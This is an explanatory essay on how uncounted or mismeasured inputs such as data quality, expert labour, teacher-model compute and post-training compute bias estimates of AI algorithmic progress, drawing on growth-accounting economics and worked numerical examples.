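# Uncounted and mismeasured inputs in estimates of AI research productivity

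## What the residual is and how a missing input inflates it

An AI model's capability depends on how much computation its developer used to train it and how well the developer used that computation. To separate the two, people who study AI progress count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and compare its growth with the growth in capability. Capability has grown faster than compute alone would explain, and the gap is usually called algorithmic progress or software progress. Forecasters use it to measure how productive AI research is and to help estimate how fast AI would advance if AI systems took over the research.

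A more neutral name for this quantity is the residual, the growth in capability, expressed as equivalent compute, that measured inputs do not explain. Analysts calculate it by subtraction because they cannot observe it directly, so it includes the effect of everything that raised capability but that they did not count. This can include cleaner training text, thousands of hours of expert labour, or unrecorded compute, as well as better training methods.

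### The residual in economics

Economists ran into the same problem in the 1950s, when they asked how much of the growth in national output came from additional labour and capital. Robert Solow published the standard method in 1957, and Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, gives a modern derivation. It starts from a production function,

$$Q = A \cdot F(K, L)$$

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour, and A is a multiplier that raises output from given amounts of both. Output growth then splits into the growth of capital times a weight, the growth of labour times a weight, and the growth of A. Each weight is an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one percent. Elasticities are hard to observe. But if each input earns the value of what its last unit adds, its elasticity equals its share of national income, and statisticians do record that.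 With $g$ for a growth rate and $s$ for an income share, the Solow residual is

$$g_A = g_Q - s_K\,g_K - s_L\,g_L$$

If output grows 3.5% a year, capital grows 3% with a share of 0.3, and labour grows 1% with a share of 0.7, the inputs account for 1.6 percentage points of growth and the residual is 1.9 points.

A year before Solow, Abramovitz (1956) made a similar calculation with index numbers in *Resource and Output Trends in the United States Since 1870*. Between the decade 1869–78 and the decade 1944–53, American net national product per head roughly quadrupled. Hours worked per head fell 6% and capital per head tripled. An index combining the two rose only 14%, so output per unit of input rose by about 250%. Moving the base of the index back to the 1870s raised input growth to 44%, but productivity still rose 175%. Abramovitz called the result "some sort of measure of our ignorance"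 about the causes of growth.

Abramovitz also thought the statistics of the day overstated the growth of productivity, because they probably understated the growth of inputs. They counted hours of work without much regard to who was working them, and they counted as capital only land, structures, equipment, inventories and foreign claims. They did not count spending on health, education, training and research as an input, although it also raises later output. He nonetheless expected a "huge area" to remain after every such correction. Economists long disputed the size of that remainder, and in 1967 Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches were sceptical that much would remain.

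Hulten divides the residual into parts economists want, such as technical and organisational innovation, and parts they don't, such as measurement error and omitted variables. If the unwanted parts were random, they might cancel out. But an input that keeps growing and is left out every year always biases the residual in the same direction. In *Productivity, R&D, and the Data Constraint*, Griliches (1998) describes the economists who first found large residuals as embarrassed by them, but says they still attributed them to technical change. The label "algorithmic progress" likewise assigns a cause to a number calculated by subtraction.

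### Effective compute

National output has a natural unit, money at constant prices. Capability has none, so AI researchers borrow the unit of its best-measured input. They choose a baseline year and ask how much compute a developer with that year's methods would have needed to reach today's capability. The answer is today's effective compute. Anson Ho gives the usual definition in a 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI: effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since the baseline. With E for effective compute, C for training compute and A for efficiency,

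$$E = A \times C, \qquad \text{residual growth} = \frac{\text{growth factor of } E}{\text{growth factor of } C}$$

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that physical training compute grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023, and that better methods contributed a further factor of 22,000. Effective compute therefore grew about 22 billion-fold. They are cautious about this product because they did not see an efficiency gain of 22,000×, or even 10,000×, anywhere in their data. The 22,000 figure comes from compounding a yearly rate.

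The analogy with economics is weaker for the weights, which Solow could take from income shares. No market data show how much a tenfold increase in compute improves capability, so an AI analyst has to estimate that slope from existing models. Errors in the compute figures can distort an AI residual, just as errors in capital figures can distort an economic one. Errors in the estimated slope can distort it too.

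### The size of the bias

Let Y be capability, on a scale where multiplying compute by a fixed factor always adds the same amount. Suppose capability also depends on a second input D, which the analyst has not counted. D might be the hours that experts spend writing training tasks. Then

$$Y = b_C(\log C + \log A) + b_D \log D + \text{constant}$$

The weight $b_C$ is the capability gained when log C rises by one, $b_D$ is the same for D, and A is the true efficiency gain in units of compute. The analyst knows Y, C and $b_C$. To turn a year's rise in capability into effective compute, the analyst divides it by $b_C$:

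$$\Delta\log E = \Delta\log C + \Delta\log A + \frac{b_D}{b_C}\,\Delta\log D$$

Subtracting the growth of compute leaves the measured residual, R:

$$\Delta\log R = \Delta\log A + \frac{b_D}{b_C}\,\Delta\log D$$

In logarithms, the measured residual is therefore the true residual plus $b_D/b_C$ times the growth of the missing input D, where $b_D/b_C$ is how strongly D acts relative to compute. In growth factors, it is the true residual multiplied by D's growth factor raised to the power $b_D/b_C$.

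In an invented example, effective compute grows 24× in a year and training compute grows 4×, so the measured residual is 24 ÷ 4 = 6×. Over the same year, an uncounted input grows 3×, and its weight relative to compute is 0.5. It therefore contributes a factor of 3^0.5, or about 1.73, and the true residual is 6 ÷ 1.73, or about 3.5×. This means the efficiency of research doubles every 6.7 months rather than every 4.6 months. The result depends heavily on the relative weight, which is usually the least certain number in the calculation. At a weight of 0.25, the true residual would be about 4.6×, and at a weight of 1, it would be 2×.

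Only an input's growth enters the formula, so a very large missing input does not distort the estimate if it stays constant, while a small one that triples every year can distort it considerably. If several inputs are missing, their terms add in logarithms. A missing input that shrank over the period would make research look less productive than it was.

Most accounts leave out improvements in training data, which Patel and Han (2026) measured in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of each year's published training recipe and each year's public text collection. From 2019 to 2025, at a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and better recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. An analyst who counted only compute would have attributed both gains to algorithms.

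The other case is an account of research itself, with software progress as the output and labour and compute for experiments as the inputs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in research and development at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. Counting that extra compute as an input brings the share credited to AI below 50%.

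### Errors that shrink the residual

Wrong compute figures can bias the result in either direction. If effective compute again grows 24×, and the analyst records compute growth of 4× when the true figure is 3×, the published residual is 24 ÷ 4 = 6× instead of 24 ÷ 3 = 8×. Overstating compute growth therefore makes research look less productive than it was, while understating it, for instance by missing a new stage of training that uses more compute every year, has the opposite effect.

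Mismeasuring an input by the same proportion every year does not affect the residual. If recorded compute is always half of what developers used, the ratio of one year's figure to the previous year's is still correct, and the residual depends only on that ratio. The residual becomes wrong when the uncounted share changes during the period, as it does when developers adopt a compute-intensive practice that their published figures do not cover.

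An omitted input can also bias the slope, and the residual then comes out too small instead of too large. The formula above holds if the analyst estimated $b_C$ from training runs in which D stayed the same. Suppose the analyst instead compared large models with small ones, and the developers of the large ones had also bought more of D, in the same proportion in which the two inputs grew over time. The estimated slope would then attribute D's contribution to compute. With the invented numbers, the slope is about 1.4 times too steep, so effective compute appears to grow a little under 10× instead of 24×, and the residual is 2.4×, below the true 3.5×. Adjusting it downwards for the missing input would increase the error. Before applying the formula, it therefore helps to find out which models the slope came from and what else differed among them.

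*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a study of office work, has a similar problem. Merali gave work tasks to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, and randomly assigned each person to one of thirteen language models or to no model. People finished about 8.3% faster for each year newer their model was. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a time saving of about 6%. Compute grew roughly sixfold a year, so it accounted for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points. Merali calls the other 3.5 points "effectively the Solow residual of AI production", and counts users' learning in it along with better architectures and software.

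The split is unreliable. The compute effect has a p-value of about 0.31, so the data are compatible with compute having contributed nothing and the residual being the whole 8.3%. Merali also estimated the compute slope in a regression that used compute in place of release date. Newer models tend to have more compute, so the slope probably includes some of the algorithmic progress that the subtraction was supposed to isolate, which would make the residual too small.

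### The estimates that need correcting

Three figures recur in discussions of AI research productivity. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues gives the one that forecasters used for some time, about 3× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) gives a larger one. The third is Anson Ho's own judgement, in the 2026 essay, after a review of the literature. The three figures leave out different things. In the table, post-training is everything a developer does to a model after its first, long training on raw text. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher.

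| Estimate | Residual growth per year | Method | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | about 3× (95% interval 1.8× to 6.3×) | Scaling law with a time trend, fitted to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | All of post-training; data quality, human work and engineering as separate inputs |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6× (1× to 50× across model families) | Slope of benchmark capability on compute within three model families | Every input except training compute; much post-training compute |
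| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | about 10× (80% interval 2× to 50×) | Judgement from published estimates and case studies | Data quality and human work as separate inputs; often the compute behind teacher models |

The 2024 estimate is based on a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error on unseen text from its number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) and the amount of text it learned from. Ho and colleagues added a time trend that lets each parameter and word of text count for more each year. The speed of that trend is the residual. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months; the table shows this interval as yearly factors. They tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that predicted best had a median halving time of 7.8 months and a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

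That equation includes dataset size but not dataset quality, and the paper states that its method cannot distinguish better text from better use of text. Developers also adopted new methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the contributions of each hard to separate, as Epoch AI notes in its own summary of the work. A later recalculation on updated data kept the central estimate at 3× but widened the interval to between 1.5× and 64×.

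The 2025 paper gets around the second difficulty. Its capability scale combines scores from 38 benchmarks for 179 models, and its equation is short: capability equals k times the logarithm of training compute, plus a term b. Ho and colleagues estimated k separately within each of three generations of Llama, Meta's openly released models. Models of one generation differ in size but share a recipe and data, so the slope should reflect compute and little else. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and dividing the second number by the first gives the yearly gain in logarithms:

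$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.297}{0.168}\right) \approx 6$$

The term b covers all capability that compute does not explain, so it includes the effects of better data and paid expert work as well as algorithms. The paper excludes distilled models, whose abilities come partly from compute spent on the teacher model, so less compute goes uncounted than otherwise would. Models trained on large amounts of machine-written text may also get some of their abilities from compute spent on the models that wrote it.

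Most of the uncertainty comes from the slope, k. The first two Llama generations imply residuals of 5× and 4×, while Llama 3.1, with a k of only 0.12, implies about 20×. A low k raises the residual in two ways. It attributes less of the observed gain to compute, which leaves more in b, and it makes a given b equivalent to more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Because k is also in the denominator of the omitted-input formula, a low k means a larger correction for each missing input. Ho and colleagues also assume that an efficiency gain is the same size for small and large training runs, which is open to doubt.

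Ho calls the 10× figure a personal best guess that might change from day to day. It is meant to cover post-training, which earlier estimates capture only in part because developers publish so little about the compute they spend there. Ho defines "software" as algorithms and data together, so the figure includes gains from better data, and a reader who wants the productivity of algorithmic research alone has to subtract them. Compute spent on teacher models, by contrast, is usually a missing input. Ho notes that analysts typically count only the smaller model's own training, so the teacher's share shows up as a gain in efficiency.

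The essay also gives a good reason to suspect that the 10× a year does not all come from new methods. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the second should be about a million times more efficient than the first. Their designs don't differ enough to make that easy to believe. Ho thinks better data explains much of the gap, along with a few methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

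It is unclear how far any of the three figures can be trusted. Estimates in the literature range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and some methods give absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Annualising that fivefold gain gives 5¹², or more than 200 million times a year. Parker Whitfill criticised one of Ho's earlier papers for treating every laboratory as equally good at any given moment, and pointed out that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

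The correction in the invented example looks modest compared with errors of that size. It would reduce Ho's 10× to 5.8×, which is well inside the interval. But data on more models and better compute figures would narrow the interval without reducing the bias, as long as the dataset still omits the same input.

The studies behind all three figures date from 2025 or earlier, and progress has since changed pace by at least one measure, pretraining loss. This is a model's average error in predicting unseen text after the first stage of training. OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series and estimates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.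 These rates are not residuals because they include the effect of growing compute, so the acceleration could reflect bigger training runs, better methods, better data or some mixture.

Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Benchmark scores do depend on it, so an analyst who measures capability with benchmarks but counts only pretraining compute includes the second stage's gains but omits the compute used to produce them.

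## Deciding what counts as an input and what counts as productivity

Compute is clearly an input, but other things that go into a model are harder to classify. For example, a developer may pay mathematicians to write worked proofs, or find a better way to select useful pages from a web crawl. Both improve the training data. To measure the productivity of AI research, an analyst should subtract the effect of the proofs and keep the effect of the selection method. Economists argued for years over a similar boundary, and where they drew it greatly changed their residual.

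### How far economists could shrink the residual

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, proposed that the residual would nearly vanish if statisticians measured outputs and inputs correctly. They made five successive corrections to data for the American private economy from 1945 to 1965, when output grew about 3.5% a year.

| Correction, added to those above it | Residual, % a year | Output growth explained by inputs |
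|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 52.4% |
| Method of adding up outputs and inputs | 1.49 | 54.3% |
| Prices of investment goods | 1.41 | 61.0% |
| Hours of use of capital and labour | 0.96 | 71.6% |
| Mix of capital | 0.58 | 82.7% |
| Mix of labour, by schooling | 0.10 | 96.7% |

The price correction mattered because official statisticians had measured the price of new buildings mostly by wages and the cost of materials. Builders had become more productive, so this index rose faster than the true price of a building, and the same spending appeared to buy less capital than it did. Jorgenson and Griliches corrected for the mix of capital by weighting each type of asset by the value of a year's use instead of its purchase price, and for the mix of labour by weighting hours by wages. In 1963, an hour worked by a man with four years of college counted for nearly four times as much as one worked by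 a man with less than five years of schooling.

The correction for hours of use was the weakest. Jorgenson and Griliches had data on how intensively factories ran their electric motors, and they assumed that the use of all other capital had risen at the same rate. Edward Denison rejected this assumption in *Some Major Issues in Productivity Analysis* (1969). The machinery that those motors drove made up at most 1.4% of total input, and he estimated that its use rose by 1.16% a year, which gives a correction of 0.016 percentage points a year, or perhaps 0.03 on more generous assumptions. For 1950 to 1962, Jorgenson and Griliches had in effect multiplied a growth rate of 1.60% by the 36.2% weight of all capital and land, which gives 0.58 points. (The drop in the table is smaller because it includes a correction to labour that worked in the opposite direction.) Their figure implied that people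 were also using houses, office furniture and farmland for more hours every year, and Denison objected, asking of the farmland, "Have the seasons changed?" He also noted that the capital figures might already include some of the increase, since a more reliable machine runs for longer but also costs more.

Starting the series in 1945 also helped make the residual small. If the same corrected series starts in 1948, productivity grows 0.74% a year instead of 0.10%. For 1950 to 1962, Denison estimated growth of about 1.4% a year, while the corrected series gave 0.3%. The adjustment for the use of capital accounted for more than half of that gap.

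Ramey (2021), in *The Evolution of the Measurement of Productivity*, describes how the two sides then moved closer together, with Jorgenson and Griliches attributing much more growth to productivity in 1972. Griliches (1988), in *Hedonic Price Indexes and the Measurement of Capital and Productivity*, reports that their original corrections had explained 94% of measured productivity growth, but that they could explain 43% after he and Jorgenson conceded most of the utilization adjustment.

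That is still a large share, and the correction for schooling was left unchanged. Denison had used a different procedure to calculate the effect of schooling on the quality of labour and got the same figure, 0.75% a year. Both sides had wage data for each group of workers. For utilization, however, Jorgenson and Griliches had taken a figure for one kind of machine and applied it to the whole economy. An AI analyst who applies one laboratory's spending on expert data, or its rate of chip use, to the whole industry runs the same risk.

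Jorgenson and Griliches required anyone who claims that an input has improved to show what the better version adds, using evidence other than the residual. An adjustment inferred from the residual shrinks it by definition. In AI, it would be circular to observe that models have improved faster than compute explains, attribute the difference to better data, and then subtract it. Patel and Han's experiments avoid this problem because they measure the effect of better text directly, but they don't show whether developers had to pay for the improvement again with each model.

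### Buying data and learning how to make it

Jorgenson and Griliches took their definition of productivity from Abramovitz, who limited it to the effect of "costless" advances. Anything that has a cost, which he defined as "the employment of scarce resources with alternative uses", is an input. Read literally, this makes research an input too, because scientists draw salaries and use equipment. Hulten points out that national statistics generally include research staff and equipment in labour and capital. If the statistics are accurate, the national residual then contains only improvements that cost nothing and the benefits of research to people who did not pay for it.

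Accounts of AI progress, by contrast, usually count the compute that trained the model as the input and leave out researchers' salaries and the compute for experiments. The residual therefore includes the results of paid research, which forecasters want to measure. Salaries and experiments belong in the separate account of research itself. Subtracting their contribution from the growth in capability as well would make research look unproductive by construction, since only accidental discoveries and gains borrowed from other laboratories would remain. In an account of AI capability, then, "costless" has to mean that a method costs nothing to reuse, however much it cost to find.

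Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, draws much the same line within training data. He counts a company's payments to people who write or label individual examples as spending on data, but counts its staff's work on better processes for making or choosing data as research and development. The second category includes developing better mixtures of web text, such as FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The people who design such a mixture need almost no understanding of the individual documents in it.

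Greenblatt also thinks that direct spending on human-made data explains only a modest part of recent progress, because companies spend much more on researchers and especially on compute for experiments. He estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that progress would be less than 25% slower if each company had to hold its spending on human-made data at about $100 million a year. Part of his reasoning is that AI models have become good at producing training tasks, which reduces the need for human authors. The analyst then has to look for a different input, because a developer whose models write the tasks spends money on compute instead of wages.

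The distinction also helps with a disagreement over whether data gains belong in software progress. Beren Millidge has argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better data, and one reply was that this may be true but it "still counts". That reply is right for a forecast of capability, because the models improve whichever category the gain falls under. A company can identify a skill its models lack, pay for data that teaches it, add the data to the next training run and repeat the process for as long as it can afford to. But a gain that a company bought with three times as many expert hours doesn't show that its researchers got better at their work, so an estimate of research productivity should count only the improvement in how well the company uses those hours.

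### A test for doubtful cases

Three questions are enough to classify most items:

- Must the developer buy it again for each model?
- Does its quantity grow with the budget?
- Can a rival copy it free of charge?

The answers are typically yes, yes and no for an input, and no, no and yes for a gain in productivity. The question about the budget resembles the criterion of Denison, who preferred to count an effect as productivity if decisions about saving and investment did not determine its size.

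The table applies the questions to four things a developer might use. A filtering classifier is a small model that scores web pages so the developer can discard the poor ones. An attention kernel is the low-level program that runs one of a language model's main operations on a chip. A grader scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

| Item | Bought again for each model? | Grows with the budget? | Free for a rival to copy? | Classification |
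|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering classifier | No | No | Yes, once the method is public | Productivity |
| Expert-written proofs | Mostly | Yes | No, unless the owner releases them | Input |
| Faster attention kernel | No, until the chips change | No | Yes, once the code is public | Productivity |
| Grader: general design | No | No | Yes, once the method is public | Productivity |
| Grader: checks for each task | Mostly | Yes | No, unless the owner releases them | Input |

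The classifier is the simplest case. Its designers may have paid for labelled pages to train it, but they can run it on next year's crawl without buying more, and a company with ten times the budget does not need ten classifiers. Scoring billions of pages still takes compute every time, and that compute is an input.

The proofs are harder to count, because they don't wear out and the developer can train the next model on them too. But a model that can already solve those problems has less to learn from them, so the developer has to commission harder ones. The collection is therefore like a stock of machinery that loses value with age. An analyst who has the data should estimate how much useful material the developer holds each year, excluding what has become too easy, instead of using that year's spending alone. If a developer doubles its spending in a year but most of its old proofs have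 become useless, the value of its stock grows by less than the value of the new proofs.

A faster kernel is a productivity gain by all three questions, but it may not appear in the residual. It performs the same calculation in less time, so a given training run still uses the same number of FLOP, but the developer can do a longer run on the same chips in the same time. The gain shows up as growth in compute if the analyst measures compute in FLOP, but stays in the residual if the analyst measures it in chip-hours or dollars. Either choice works, as long as nobody counts the gain twice by adding a separate term for faster kernels.

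A grader has to be split into its general design and the tests written for each task. For programming tasks, the design might be a system that runs a model's code in an isolated workspace and awards points for each test passed. The company can use that design for every task, but someone still has to write the tests for each one, and ten times as many tasks need roughly ten times as many tests. If the grader is itself a language model, the compute used to run it should be counted with the rest of the compute.

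The question about rivals is more useful when it asks what a rival could do after learning how something works. A rival who reads a description of a good filter can build one cheaply, but one who learns that expert proofs are useful still has to pay experts to write them. Ease of copying and secrecy don't separate these cases, because copying a file costs almost nothing whether it contains a program or ten thousand proofs, and companies keep both secret. Later users get a public dataset free, but it is still an input in an account of the whole industry because somebody paid to make it. The analyst should count that cost only once.

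When the answers conflict, the answer to the budget question should usually take priority, because omitting an input distorts the residual only if the input's quantity changes. Some cases will remain a matter of taste. Denison thought the placement of a disputed item made little difference to careful readers, because they could move it, and Griliches called the choice of heading "semantics" as long as someone measured the change. But readers can move an item only if they know its size, so analysts should report each disputed item separately instead of only including it in a total.

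### Leaving an input out and counting a gain twice

An analyst who has classified the items can still go wrong in two opposite ways. In the previous section's invented example, leaving out expert hours, an input, raised the residual from about 3.5× to 6×.

Analysts can double count if they add the missing input but don't recalculate the residual. The factors are then 4× for compute, 1.73× for expert work and 6× for research, which multiply to almost 42×, although effective compute grew only 24×. A forecaster who extrapolated each factor separately would expect far too much progress. Analysts can catch this mistake by checking that the factors multiply to the total.

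The check doesn't catch an input counted twice under different names. Suppose the analyst divides by 1.73 for the growth in expert hours, then finds an experiment showing that the year's new training data was worth 1.73× compute, and divides by that as well. If the experts wrote the new data, both figures describe the same gain. The residual falls to 2×, well below the true 3.5×, yet the four factors in the account still multiply to 24×. Denison raised this kind of objection about reliable machines, whose longer hours may already be in the capital figures. The analyst has to know what each figure includes to find such overlaps. They are especially likely between spending records and experiments on data, which measure what a company paid for its data and what effect that data had.

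### Assets that take time to build

These examples all assume that an uncounted input raises capability in the year the developer pays for it. Some investments take longer, and they can make the residual too small before they make it too large. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes this pattern for technologies with uses across the whole economy, such as computers. To benefit from them, firms also have to invest in intangible assets, such as new business processes and staff training, which national accounts measure poorly.

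While a firm is building these assets, statisticians count the labour and equipment it uses but miss much of the resulting output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the assets help the firm produce goods and services that statisticians do count, but statisticians don't count the assets as an input, so measured productivity growth is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips before it rises, which gives the J-curve its name.

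After adjusting for intangible assets related to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. In the 2018 version of the paper, they put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it had widened by 2017. They also found that the effects of AI-related intangible assets were "small but growing".

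Jorgenson and Griliches's 1967 corrections had already shown that missing investment affects both measured inputs and measured output. Correcting the prices of investment goods raised annual input growth from 1.84% to 2.19%, because the economy had more capital than the statistics showed. It also raised output growth from 3.39% to 3.59%, because new buildings and machines are part of output. The residual fell by only 0.08 percentage points.

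AI companies build assets of this kind too. A laboratory may spend a year on training tasks, graders and data-processing software before any model benefits from them. If staff and experiments are counted as the inputs to research, the work is counted in that year but the efficiency gain appears later. Suppose that 1,000 researchers normally make training 3× more efficient each year, and that the logarithm of the gain is proportional to the number of researchers working on it. One year, 200 of them build training tasks instead, and the gain falls to 3^0.8, or about 2.4×. The next year all 1,000 return to their usual work, and the finished tasks multiply the gain by 1.5, for a total of 4.5×. Research seems to slump and then accelerate sharply, although the same staff worked equally hard in both years. The average gain over the two years is about 3.3× a year.

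The early dip appears only if the analyst counts the resources that went into building the asset. An account of capability with training compute as its only input would leave out the 200 researchers' time. Its residual would still fall in the first year if their absence slowed other work. If the company instead hired 200 extra people to write the tasks, the residual would not fall, and the account would show only the later jump. In both kinds of account, an estimate from a single year can mislead if the company was building or starting to use a large asset that year. Averaging over the whole period of construction and use removes most of the timing distortion, but the analyst still has to subtract the contribution of any tasks the company bought.

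## Counting all the compute that went into a model

Training compute is the natural input to measure first, because every estimate of the residual depends on it. Developers of leading models rarely publish how much they used, so outsiders have to infer it.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it predicts a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of tokens, training compute is therefore

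$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these, N is the number of active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilization}$$

Utilization is the share of the chips' rated peak performance that goes into useful calculation, and outsiders usually have to assume a value for it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pretraining and less for reinforcement learning.

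The 6ND rule works well for models whose developers publish N and D. For closed models, outsiders guess both numbers, partly from what the developer charges to run the model. The rule also leaves out the extra compute that long documents require, work lost when a training run crashes, and much of reinforcement learning.

The hardware method can include lost work, but only if the analyst knows how long the chips were busy and that they were all working on the same model. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI relied partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona to estimate that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for between 90 and 165 days. Those ranges imply between 86 million and 396 million chip-hours, a 4.6-fold difference that doesn't include uncertainty about utilization.

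Inferring the missing compute from a model's benchmark scores would be circular, because it assumes a relationship between compute and capability, and the analyst needs the compute figure to estimate that relationship.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their compute estimates. According to Kaplan, the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites a later clarification on Twitter.

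Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the same forum, replied to the post with a revised guess for the compute used to train Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP under the 6ND rule. The new guess is about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly a quarter as much.

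Nesov's hardware estimate fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. The rest of the reduction comes from the number format. Nesov now thinks Anthropic may have used 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and an H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations per second. So an analyst who knew exactly how many chips Anthropic used, and for how long, could still be wrong about the FLOP by a factor of two.

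The disclosure covers only "most" of one company's models, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, probably used more compute. Epoch AI had projected from public estimates that about 30 models across the industry would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, starting with xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. If other developers also used less than outsiders believed, that projection is too high.

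### What an overestimate does to the residual

As explained earlier, the residual is unaffected if the estimates are too high by the same factor in both years. If the factor changes, the measured residual equals the true residual multiplied by the earlier year's factor and divided by the later year's. In the invented figures below, effective compute grows 24× between the two years.

| Compute estimate | First year, FLOP | Second year, FLOP | Growth | Residual |
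|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in both years | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3× | 8× |
| Twice the true figure in both years | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 3× | 8× |
| 1.5 times the true figure, then 3 times | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 6× | 4× |
| Twice the true figure, then correct | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5× | 16× |

The last row describes an easy mistake to make after a disclosure like Kaplan's. An analyst lowers the compute estimates for 2026 models but not for older ones, and concludes that research has suddenly become far more productive. If the older estimates were also too high, much of that apparent acceleration comes from revising only the newer ones.

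There is some evidence that estimates of training compute were already too high more than a year before Kaplan's statement. In March 2025, the programmer Simon Willison's blog carried a correction to an article about AI models. Anthropic had told the article's author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). At $2 per chip-hour and 35% utilization, $30 million buys about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so at least one estimate was several times too high.

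The overestimates may also have grown. OpenAI used to increase training compute by about 100× with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, so extending the old trend would have produced a large overestimate. Company spending is also a poor guide to the size of a training run, because it includes the cost of serving customers and running experiments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's spending has grown about 3× a year. If final training runs have grown more slowly than total spending, an analyst who scales them up at the same rate will overestimate them by more each year.

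The estimate of about 6× a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* illustrates how much this could matter. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year. With their average compute slope of 0.168, that is equivalent to effective compute growing about 26× a year. If 6× of that is the residual, training compute grew about 4.5× a year, though this figure is approximate because they fitted the two trends separately. If compute had really grown 3× a year, the residual would be almost 9×. The slope would not change, because it comes from Meta's Llama models, whose sizes and token counts Meta published.

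If an analyst estimates the slope from closed models and the overestimates of compute are worst for the largest ones, compute appears to vary more between models than it does, and the estimated slope is too shallow. Effective compute then appears to grow too fast, which raises the residual and offsets some of the downward error.

Kaplan's statement therefore doesn't justify raising or lowering an existing residual by any particular amount. That would require corrected figures for at least two dates.

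### Compute outside the final run

Even an exact figure for the final training run omits other compute that the developer used to build the model. The table applies the test from the previous section, sorting the main items by whether the developer has to repeat the work for each model. The "model" account explains a model's capability from its inputs, and the "research" account explains how the developer found better methods.

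| Use of compute | Repeated for each model? | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and grading answers for reinforcement learning | Yes | Model |
| Generating synthetic training text | Mostly | Model |
| Filtering web text | For each new collection | Model |
| Training a teacher model | No, one teacher can serve many students | Model, counted once |
| Work lost when a final run crashes | Yes, in varying amounts | Model |
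| A large run abandoned because its design failed | No | Research |
| Small experiments with new methods | No | Research |

Reinforcement learning needs separate treatment because much of its compute goes into generating answers, many of which the developer never uses to adjust the model. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of answers, and the developer trains it on the best quarter. Generating the answers takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training on the selected quarter takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An analyst who applies the 6ND rule to the training tokens counts only the training and misses more than half of the compute.

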